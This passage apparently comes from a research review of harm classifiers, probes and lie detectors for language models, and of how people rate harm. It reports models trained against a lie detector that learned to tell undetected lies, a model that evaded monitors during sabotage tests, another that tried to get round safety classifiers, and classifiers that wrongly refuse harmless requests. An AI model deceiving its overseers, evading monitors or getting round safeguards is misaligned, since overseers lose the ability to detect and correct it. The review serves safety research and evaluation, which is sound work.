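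David and Fomin tested whether asking the model to classify each request would improve the probe. They appended a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, read the activations at the end of the instruction, and removed it before the model answered the user. The average AUC rose by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen, whose AUC was already near the maximum.

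David and Fomin then replaced "malicious" and "benign" with "A" and "B" without explaining the letters. The gains were 3.6 points for Llama, 2.7 for Gemma and 1.2 for Qwen. For Llama and Gemma, the meaningful and meaningless labels gave results close enough to pass a statistical test of equivalence. Naming the real property helped only when the threshold allowed just 1% false alarms, and David and Fomin call that measurement noisy.

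Ranking depended on the instruction to classify. On Llama, an unrelated sentence about the ocean had no effect, and an instruction to read the message carefully had no effect on average. But the instruction to read carefully helped on some datasets and lowered the AUC on another from 83% to 63%. A developer who looked only at the mean could have chosen an instruction that made the monitor much worse at detecting one kind of attack.

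The result with the letters shows that a rise in AUC after asking about malice isn't evidence that the question directed the probe towards malice, since a question about nothing in particular worked as well. David and Fomin expressly don't claim that their probe reads true harmfulness. Their experiment measures error on unfamiliar datasets and shows how to reduce it, but doesn't establish whether the remaining errors come from wrong grounding. In earlier work, Fomin found that such classifiers' AUC was 8 to 16 points lower on datasets left out of training than in ordinary testing, and that the dataset-specific features he examined didn't cause the drop. So trigger words and sentence patterns may not fully explain poor transfer.

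### Training a model against a lie detector

In all the tests so far, the texts did not change in response to the classifier's outputs. Developers may also use a predicate's outputs to train a model, which can then adapt to the predicate's mistakes. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on this, with a probe as the predicate for "deceptive".

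They created 65,000 examples in which an assistant receives several facts and a question about one of them, with a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable material to children, and a company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. An answer counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts what came earlier in the conversation. This definition is much narrower than the everyday meaning, but it makes nearly every answer either clearly deceptive or clearly not, while it is seldom so clear whether something is "harmful".

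Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, on 5% of the examples. They used it to simulate human labellers who prefer a deceptive answer as long as they don't know it is deceptive. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Cundy and Gleave then trained models on the resulting preferences and used GPT-4o to measure how often the models lied. GPT-4o's judgements matched human ones 91% of the time.

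They compared two training methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours the ones that a reward model scores highest. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers and doesn't try out its own. Three of the trained models gave these results on 100 questions:

| Training method | Lies the detector catches in the original data | Answers from the trained model that are lies |
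|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying increased abruptly as the detector got worse. The models were overwhelmingly deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and mostly honest when it caught many more. With DPO, lying increased gradually as the detector got worse, but stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.

The rewards help to explain the abrupt change. If a detector catches a fraction *t* of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

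2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

This exceeds the truthful answer's 1 only if *t* is below one third. Yet GRPO produced lying models even when the detector caught two thirds of lies. The models must have learned to tell the kinds of lies the detector misses, not merely to lie more often. This is the same selection effect as in the chat assistant example, where the best-scoring drafts could contain all of the classifier's misses. The detector that caught 57% of lies in the original data missed nearly all the lies of the model trained against it.

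Cundy and Gleave also varied a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point, which was a fairly honest chat model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty reduced deception towards zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies about 90% of the time. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. So the trained model's honesty depended partly on starting from an honest model and staying close to it.

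The experiment shows how training can multiply a predicate's errors. Cundy and Gleave also found that the detector responded somewhat to how an answer was phrased, which indicates that its grounding was partly wrong, but they didn't measure leakage. Many of the lies the detector missed still scored higher than truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

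The thresholds of 70% and 90% may not apply elsewhere. The experiment used one dataset and simulated labellers, and the detector's training examples came from the same distribution as the test questions. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and showed no clear trend with size. A more accurate reward model generally led to more deception, because it was better at learning which lies the detector missed. Larger models might therefore find such lies even when they are rarer, although detectors also tend to improve with model size.

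For developers who train with a lie detector anyway, Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of relevant lies, a low-exploration training method such as DPO, and a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model. They also recommend using a separate monitor, kept out of the model's training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. This monitor should be trained on different examples of lying, or it may miss the same lies as the detector.

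## Harm classifiers in deployed AI systems

A company that runs a harm classifier on live traffic first has to define "harmful", and its definition is usually much narrower than the ordinary meaning. The classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI describe in most detail cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and, more recently, cyberattacks. If a chatbot helps somebody commit tax fraud, a weapons classifier that outputs "harmless" is correct under its policy, so other safeguards have to deal with the fraud.

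A deployed classifier can fail because the policy it is meant to follow doesn't match what is actually harmful, or because it doesn't follow that policy accurately. Developers mostly measure how well the classifier follows the policy.

### From a written constitution to a blocked answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. The system is based on a "constitution", a list of plain-English rules that name restricted and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, restricted content includes how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry.

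A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests then writes questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Each example gets its label from the rule the model was given when it wrote the text, so nobody has to judge the examples one by one. If the model misapplies a rule, the examples it writes can be mislabeled. Sharma and colleagues also translated and paraphrased the examples, and added ordinary harmless conversations from contractors.

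One classifier trained on this data checks the user's prompt. Another estimates, after every token of the answer, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer once this probability passes a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms, then chose the combination of thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. For example, the system could refuse at most 5% of single-message conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A safety proof would need a limit on missed attacks, which this method doesn't set.

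The first prototype tested was so strict that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get past it and obtain answers to ten CBRN questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so misses can vary a lot between questions even within one narrow policy.

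A later version, for chemical weapons only, was far more usable. It blocked over 95% of a held-out set of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused about 19 more of 5,000 real conversations (0.38 percentage points) and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. However, the set of attacks was fixed, so the test didn't measure how well this version would block a person who adjusted to its responses.

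The count of misses also depends on a learned predicate, because another language model classified each answer as harmful or not by comparing it with a list of expected details. Sharma and colleagues found that long answers could earn points while containing little useful information, and that the grader did not reliably distinguish harmless knowledge from instructions someone could act on. They think many high-scoring answers were much less helpful to an attacker than their scores implied.

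A correct label has no effect unless the software acts on it. During the test, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues traced what first looked like a complete success against the safeguards to this bug.

### The 2026 successor

Some answers can be recognised as harmful only when read with the request that produced them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate classifiers for prompts and answers with one that judges both together. This took more compute, so they added a first stage that needs little. In the final system, a probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

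In the development experiments, the probe learned from the scores of a larger classifier, which had learned from text generated using the constitution's account of what is "harmful". Training the probe directly on the original synthetic labels worked about as well, so using the classifier's scores instead seems to have done little damage. But none of these steps included an observation of actual harm.

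The table compares four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's on more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | Cost relative to the older design | Serious failures | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (older design) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
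| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design clearly uses much less compute. The evidence that it is the most robust is weaker, because it rests on a single failure. If it failed as often as the older design, testers would expect about 3.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments between some rounds.

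The results also depend on who does the testing. In the bounty programme, nobody found a single method that got full answers to every question against the third design in the table. Expert testers outside the programme found one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of "shadow deployment", in which a classifier runs on real traffic without affecting what users see. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but that figure was measured with a different constitution, on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Their version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement doesn't come from the new architecture.

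They did find some evidence that two learned predicates can miss different cases. On attacks collected from human testers, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also caught more attacks than combining two classifiers. This is encouraging, since all of them learned from the same kind of data and might have missed the same attacks. But all of them would miss a danger that the constitution leaves out.

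The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, although all had the same overall refusal rate on WildChat. A probe that partly tracked "technical chemistry" instead of "chemical weapons" would behave like this. Cunningham and colleagues don't test that explanation, but the result shows how an average false-alarm rate can hide a higher rate for one group of users.

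Google has also added probes to live deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

### Classifiers that read the policy

Anthropic's constitution shapes the classifier during training. OpenAI has released two models that take the policy as an input instead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) explains that a developer supplies a written policy and some content, and the model reasons about the policy and returns a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for nuanced subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where speed matters less than quality.

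The gpt-oss-safeguard models grew out of an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that OpenAI trained the tool on labelling tasks and rewarded consistent judgements. OpenAI can now change a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. The trade publication TechInformed reports that the released models beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking on OpenAI's internal test of accuracy across several policies, but that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks.

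This is a level 2 specification on the scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, and its flexibility makes it harder to validate. If a developer adds the words "or could enable" to a policy, the predicate changes immediately, and an accuracy figure for the old wording may no longer apply. The model's written reasoning can help a reviewer notice a misread clause, but it doesn't prove what caused the label. The safety metrics in the technical report don't establish how accurately the models apply a policy either, because they describe how the models behave as chatbots, which isn't their intended use.

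OpenAI uses a similar model to guard GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it has broadly released. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes two tiers. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model assigns the answer to a category in a list of threats and blocks the answer if that category counts as high-risk. OpenAI's choice of which categories to block therefore serves part of the purpose that a numerical threshold serves in Anthropic's system.

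The topic classifier's task is easier than the reasoning model's because people can agree fairly well on whether a conversation is about biology, and a false alarm at this stage only uses some computing time. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on Astra's activations, which can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ, so test results for one model's classifiers don't apply to another's.

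### Narrow and broad definitions

Experts can list the restricted chemicals and the steps for making them, then check a chemical-weapons classifier against that list, but they have no such list for checking a classifier for "harmful" content.

The published rates fit the idea that broader definitions cause more false alarms, but they also show that other choices matter as much.

| System | Subject of the policy | Reported rate |
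|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, improved version | Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Constitutional Classifiers, improved version | CBRN weapons | About 1.74% of production traffic refused in error |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | CBRN weapons | 0.05% of production traffic refused |
| Claude Fable 5 | Several areas, including cybersecurity | Triggered in under 5% of sessions |

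The two improved 2025 versions used the same methods, and the one with the wider policy refused more. But the 2026 system also covers CBRN weapons and refuses only a small fraction as much, so training data and thresholds can matter more than the breadth of the policy. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* attributes the Fable 5 figure to Anthropic. That figure is a share of sessions, not messages. If each session contains 20 messages and triggers the classifier at most once, a trigger rate of 5% of sessions equals 0.25% of messages.

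Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes classifiers that detect cybersecurity use in general and take the milder action of handing the conversation to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, which suggests that the classifiers let few such tasks through to the stronger model. "Cybersecurity use" is a broad predicate, but it describes a subject, so testers can check it without deciding which uses are harmful. The drawback is that people doing legitimate security work get a weaker model.

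For cybersecurity, the policy can also depend on who is asking. OpenAI gives vetted defenders a form of access called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. A classifier needs information about the user as well as the text to apply this policy.

### What developers disclose about errors

Developers publish more about how their classifiers work than about how often each one is wrong. Sharma and colleagues published their full constitutions, so outsiders can dispute the definitions. OpenAI calls the safeguards section of the Astra card a summary of an internal report that contains details attackers could use. The section gives examples of restricted help, but not the full list of threat categories, the numerical thresholds or the share of ordinary conversations that the monitor blocks.

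OpenAI breaks down some results by category. On biology prompts, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe cases and 97.0% of dual-use ones, where the same knowledge can serve good or bad ends. It avoided needless refusals on 97.8% of harmless prompts, slightly fewer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are for the model without its monitor. OpenAI tested the monitor separately on deliberately difficult examples checked by subject experts and employees, so those results don't measure how often it would block a biology student.

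The most informative outside test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%, so Astra improved on the first measure but refused harmless requests nearly five times as often.

SecureBio's test measures OpenAI's whole system, since either the model or a classifier could refuse a request. The test also relies on SecureBio's own view of what deserves refusal, which may differ from OpenAI's policy, and SecureBio noted in its test of Sol that unrefused answers varied considerably in risk. The 17.1% figure is therefore not the share of dangerous requests that OpenAI's classifier misses. Because an outside group decided which requests were harmful, the result is a check on OpenAI's policy as well as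 its software.

Four private companies also tried to defeat Astra's safeguards, and none found an attack that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new attacks that obtained help with exploits, and OpenAI says it has put mitigations in place. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic thanks British and American government testers and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of its system, but the failure rates it reports come from its own programme.

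Astra has another monitor, which checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding the user's instructions. OpenAI warns that this monitor may miss such behaviour or detect it only after a harmful action. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection during certain sabotage tasks, the model sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. Tests like this can reveal misses because the testers know what they told the model to do.

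### What live traffic can and cannot reveal

People notice false alarms in ordinary use and complain about them. Users of Fable 5 reported refusals on their first message. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous user called seconds0 put harmless academic questions to Fable 5, and to Opus 4.8 for comparison, and counted how many the classifier blocked. seconds0 warns that Anthropic can adjust the classifier on its servers without changing the model, so any such measurement may soon be out of date.

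Complaints seem to have led to improvement, or at least coincided with it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, relays Anthropic's claim that the classifiers on that later model trigger 85% less often, and reports that triggers on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. If the benchmark's tasks are legitimate, that is good evidence of fewer false alarms. It isn't evidence about misses, because a classifier that overlooks more harm also triggers less often.

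When a harm classifier misses a dangerous request, the person who received the instructions has no reason to report it, and the conversation looks ordinary in the company's records. Misses also barely change the overall refusal rate. Suppose ten in a million exchanges are real attempts to get weapons information, and a classifier flags all ten along with 490 harmless exchanges. It refuses 0.05% of traffic. If it caught only one of the ten and flagged the same 490 harmless exchanges, it would refuse 0.0491%.

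Reports from internal monitoring have the same limitation. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that monitoring caught the model trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The monitoring found no deliberate underperformance, malicious actions or evasion of oversight. However, the 0.01% figure covers only the attempts that were caught, and finding no evasion could also mean that the monitor failed to recognise it.

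Live traffic doesn't show why a classifier fired, either. According to Mowshowitz, Claude's filters block requests to look for security flaws in compiled programs because attackers make them more often than defenders, even though some people have innocent reasons. Blocking a researcher's request is therefore correct under the policy, even if she regards it as a mistake, and retraining the classifier to follow the policy more closely wouldn't help her. She also can't tell whether the classifier applied the policy or reacted to an alarming word. To find out, a tester has to know the policy and change one feature of the request at a time, as in the paired tests on guard models.

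### Whether anyone claims a formal guarantee

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims a formal safety guarantee that depends on these classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust. OpenAI thinks any model based on deep learning is probably vulnerable to some attacks that work across many forbidden requests, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Both companies treat the classifier as one of several defences, alongside the model's own refusals and, at OpenAI, reviews of suspicious accounts.

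The closest thing to a quantitative safety argument is a simple mathematical model by Sharma and colleagues of someone following a multi-step scientific process. Based on their most successful tester, they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one. For a ten-step process, the chance of a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative and say it assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. The low figure depends mostly on independence. If an attack that succeeds at one step always succeeds at the rest, the chance stays at 60% however many steps there are.

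## Human judgement and measurement tests of what "harmful" means

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly test their classifiers against their own policies, but other people may mean something else by "harmful". So before anyone can count a classifier's errors, they have to decide what the word means. It could be defined in terms of causes and effects, by a written policy, or by the judgement of some group of people.

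### Three meanings of "harmful"

One natural definition of harm is that an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses two known problems with this definition. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. He would have died anyway, so by this definition the heart attack didn't harm him. In the other, Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he might have given to Robin. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so by this definition Batman harmed him.

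Their own definition has the form that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, in which a harmful event causes an outcome that is worse than both a default and some alternative. It uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how they affect one another. To test whether an event caused an outcome, one may change the event while holding other facts as they actually were. The cannonball didn't kill Batman. If one holds that fixed and removes the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack harmed him. Robin wasn't harmed, because he had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default was to have none, and he ended up no worse off than that.

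"Strict" harm also requires that the alternative would not actually have led to a worse outcome. Suppose a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Being unhurt has a utility of 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and the collision 0, and the default utility is 1. If we hold fixed that no collision happened, Bob would have been unhurt if the car had not steered, so steering harmed him. But the car would actually have collided if it had not steered, so the harm wasn't strict. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes that option, and Bob drives as well as he thinks, the car did strictly harm him.

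Beckers and colleagues want to show exactly where the two sides differ, not to settle this dispute. In Bob's case, the two sides differ over what the car could have done. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may be disagreeing about the default.

Researchers also disagree about how to define harm formally. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) proposes a definition that compares a person's action with a default action instead of using a default utility. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor may follow the clinical guidelines and still cause a terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, this definition implies that the doctor did no harm, which they think is plainly wrong. A later comment in *Counterfactual harm* argues that in simple cases the "strict harm" of Beckers and colleagues is essentially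 the 2022 definition with a cut-off added, applied to the worst comparison over all possible default actions.

Whether an answer counts as harmful can depend on whether we use the causal definition, a policy or public opinion. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate prompts for harmfulness. The raters disagreed strongly about a prompt asking which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. Suppose a nurse asks this to make a ward safer, a chatbot answers, and nobody ends up worse off. The answer did no harm by the causal definition, but it is harmful under a policy against any detail about self-harm methods. If a person at risk had asked instead and acted on the same answer, it would have been harmful by the causal definition too.

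### How far raters disagree

A company that chooses public opinion as its standard has to measure it. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which somebody was trying to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They excluded 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104. Each rater answered 16 questions about every conversation, and a single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

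In-house safety experts, who write the guidelines for such work, labelled the same conversations. Their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of them. In 30% the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. A classifier that reproduced every expert label would therefore be only 66% accurate by the crowd's vote. (The questions also covered political opinions and endorsements of brands, so "unsafe" was a wider category than "harmful".)

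Most annotation projects use only three to five raters per conversation, according to Aroyo and colleagues, and the majority verdict of such a small panel depends partly on chance. Suppose 60% of a population would call a message harmful. The majority of a random panel of three would call it harmless 35% of the time, and the majority of a panel of five would do so 32% of the time. Even with 104 raters, the estimated share would have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points.

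Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts. Their 100 raters, also in the United States, each scored all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in the scores. The raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis also included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher scores, while raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower ones. These traits are evidently weak predictors of how any one person will judge a prompt.

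Carelessness doesn't fully explain the disagreement. GPT-4.1's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Li and colleagues showed it 100 ratings by the person whose judgement it had to predict, the error on new prompts fell to 0.20. Those examples would hardly have helped if people had been answering at random.

WildGuard, the guard model that often accepted harmful answers containing a refusal, did poorly on the same test. Its yes-or-no verdicts differed from people's ratings by 0.40 on average, slightly more than random scores did (0.39). A yes-or-no verdict can't come close to a rating of 50 out of 100, so WildGuard may still be useful on clear cases, but it would be a poor substitute for public opinion on borderline ones.

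### Labelling by rule and by opinion

Whether disagreement counts as a mistake depends on what the annotators were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "descriptive" labelling, in which people give their own opinion, from "prescriptive" labelling, in which they apply somebody else's rule. Different labels may both be correct if they record opinions, but if people were applying the same rule, either somebody has misapplied it or it doesn't settle the case.

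Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful, another applied detailed guidelines on hate speech, and the third got only a short definition. Agreement was much higher in the group with detailed guidelines than in the other two, where it was about equally low.

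Several papers report agreement among people applying rules to AI safety data. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three annotators applied a published safety policy to chatbot responses. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten annotators read each item with the one rule it might violate. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), annotators used very long rulebooks, including one on harassment that is over 300 lines long.

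| Study | Standard | Sample | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Own opinion | 20 people, 200 posts | 73.9% on average (κ = 0.20) |
| Röttger and colleagues | Short definition | 20 people, 200 posts | 72.5% on average (κ = 0.15) |
| Röttger and colleagues | Detailed guidelines | 20 people, 200 posts | 93.7% on average (κ = 0.78) |
| *CourtGuard* | Published safety policy | 3 people, 850 responses | 87.7% unanimous (κ = 0.79) |
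| *BabelSafe* | One rule per item | 10 people per item | 81.6% matched the dataset's label |
| Berlin and Swanda | Rulebook on non-violent crime | 3 people, 392 conversations | 69.9% unanimous |

The figure κ (Fleiss' kappa) corrects for agreement by chance. If *A* is the observed agreement and *E* the agreement expected from the overall frequency of each label, then

κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

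In the opinion group, *E* is about 67% because most of the labels were the same. An agreement of 73.9% was therefore only slightly better than chance.

The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the rulebooks, because they measure different things and the samples differ in difficulty. Agreement was 72.6% on BabelSafe's chatbot responses, which were written to fall near the boundary of a rule. Berlin and Swanda's annotators were unanimous on about 98% of conversations when they applied the rulebook for hate speech, a narrower category than non-violent crime.

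Berlin and Swanda examined the cases where most of the annotators disagreed with most of three language models, and found that people had often not followed the rulebook. For example, some flagged death threats with no specific target, which the rules exclude. The three models, from different companies, were unanimous on 91.6% of the non-violent crime cases. That makes them more consistent than people, but not necessarily more correct, since all three could misread a rule in the same way. Models without such a rulebook also disagree. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a widely used dataset.

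A designer might try to avoid the problem by asking people only about facts and then applying a rule to their answers. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with invented rules about clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. Each rule banned three factual features, such as "high sugar content" in a meal. One group of participants reported only which features were present, and the researchers counted any banned feature as a violation. Another group knew the rule and judged directly whether an object broke it. Each group labelled 2,000 objects for each rule, with 20 people per object.

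People who judged directly whether the rule was broken found fewer violations than people who labelled factual features. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and under 8 for clothing and comments. The difference persisted when Balagopalan and colleagues told the people labelling features what the labels were for. Models trained on the factual labels also found too many violations compared with the direct judgements.

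A level 4 specification has the same form, with neural networks supplying the facts and logic supplying the verdict. Even if its predicates matched people's factual answers perfectly, its verdicts could still differ from people's judgement of whether somebody broke the rule. The logic may be right and the people too lenient if the company wants the policy applied literally, but if it wants verdicts that match human judgement, it should collect that judgement directly.

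### Construct validity

Psychologists have long had to test measures of attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, which they call constructs. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea of construct validity to a wide audience in 1955. They argued that when there is no agreed right answer to compare a test with, researchers have to rely on a theory of how the attribute relates to other things and check whether the test results fit that theory.

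Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this into a practical method in 1959. They measured several attributes by several methods each and arranged all the correlations in a table. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, draw three checks from that work:

- Different measures of the same attribute should correlate strongly (convergent validity).
- They should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of other attributes (discriminant validity).
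- Measures of different attributes shouldn't correlate unduly just because they use the same method.

Suppose a classifier's "harmful" score correlates at 0.6 with a panel's ratings of harm, which is decent convergent evidence. If the score correlates at 0.7 with the same panel's ratings of rudeness, though, the classifier measures rudeness better than harm. Suppose also that the company that built it has a "rude" classifier, and the two classifiers' scores correlate at 0.9, although the panel's ratings of harm and rudeness correlate at only 0.3. Then both scores probably reflect something about how the company builds classifiers.

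The claim that a predicate means only its name is a claim of discriminant validity. Some correlation with other properties is legitimate, because harmful messages may really be ruder than harmless ones. What matters is whether a rival property R still affects the output once H is fixed. If it doesn't, then

P(Ĥ | H, R) = P(Ĥ | H)

The name is exclusive only if this holds for every rival. Accuracy on a benchmark is convergent evidence, and it can be high even when the equation fails. For example, refusal sentences changed WildGuard's verdicts even though the answers stayed as harmful as before.

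### Validity audits of AI benchmarks

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to benchmarks, which measure models much as a classifier measures texts. For *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a concept without an agreed meaning. Just over half of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend that a benchmark measure only its target, for instance by testing separately whether a model can follow the required answer format.

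Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, to test whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in the same order. For safety concepts, the rankings were often only weakly correlated. This could mean that some benchmarks are bad, or that their makers meant different things by the same word. A version of BBQ that scores accuracy is supposed to measure social bias, but its rankings agreed more closely with those of reasoning benchmarks than with those of other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias test that developers report in recent commercial model releases.

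In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HarmBench, which many developers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. They had results for 81 models on 398 prompts. If the benchmark measures a single tendency to refuse, then one number per model, θ, should predict which prompts it handles safely. In the simplest version of their analysis,

P(model handles prompt safely) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

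where *b* is the prompt's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates models, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability.

Stewart and colleagues fitted such formulas to 80% of the results and used them to predict the rest. The best formula with one tendency gave the actual results a typical probability of 72%. A formula with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text raised this to 77% with fewer parameters. So a model can have a good HarmBench score partly because it refuses to reproduce song lyrics, and readers can't tell this from the score. Stewart and colleagues accept that a mixed score may be good enough for ranking models on overall safety.

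By contrast, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed refusals on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, and found that a single factor dominated. The two results don't contradict each other, because the prompts and models differ. The single factor also needn't be sensitivity to harm, since a model that refuses anything unusual would refuse many kinds of harmful prompts together.

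A simple baseline can reveal a weak test, even without a theory of harm. On R-Judge, which tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour by agents, always answering "unsafe" beat five of the systems that *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined. More encouragingly, the paper found that scores on AgentHarm, a test of harmful behaviour by agents, had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. But the uncertainty was large (0.17 to 0.97), and the two tests partly measure the same thing.

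### A validation procedure for one predicate

These methods suggest how a developer could validate a single predicate. Take "threatening", which is narrower than "harmful" and therefore easier to test.

The developer first writes a rule defining the term. For example, a message is threatening if it states or implies that somebody intends to injure an identifiable person. Several people and several language models from different companies then use the rule to label real messages. Where they disagree, the developer amends the rule and repeats the test on new messages. Berlin and Swanda used this method, and their final rulebooks reduced disagreement between models up to 57-fold compared with a one-paragraph definition. The developer must then freeze the rule, because changing its wording later would change the property being tested.

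The next step is to list other properties that the network might have learned instead of "harmful". Obvious candidates are swearing, anger, the mention of a weapon and the sender's dialect. The list should also include properties suggested by the training data, by known failures of similar classifiers and by the way the labels were made, such as "an annotator in a hurry would flag this".

For each rival, the developer writes matched messages in which the threat and the rival vary separately. "It would be a pity if anything happened to your daughter" is a threat without swearing, and plenty of football fans swear without threatening anyone. The results might look like this:

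| | Flagged, with swearing | Flagged, without swearing |
|---|---|---|
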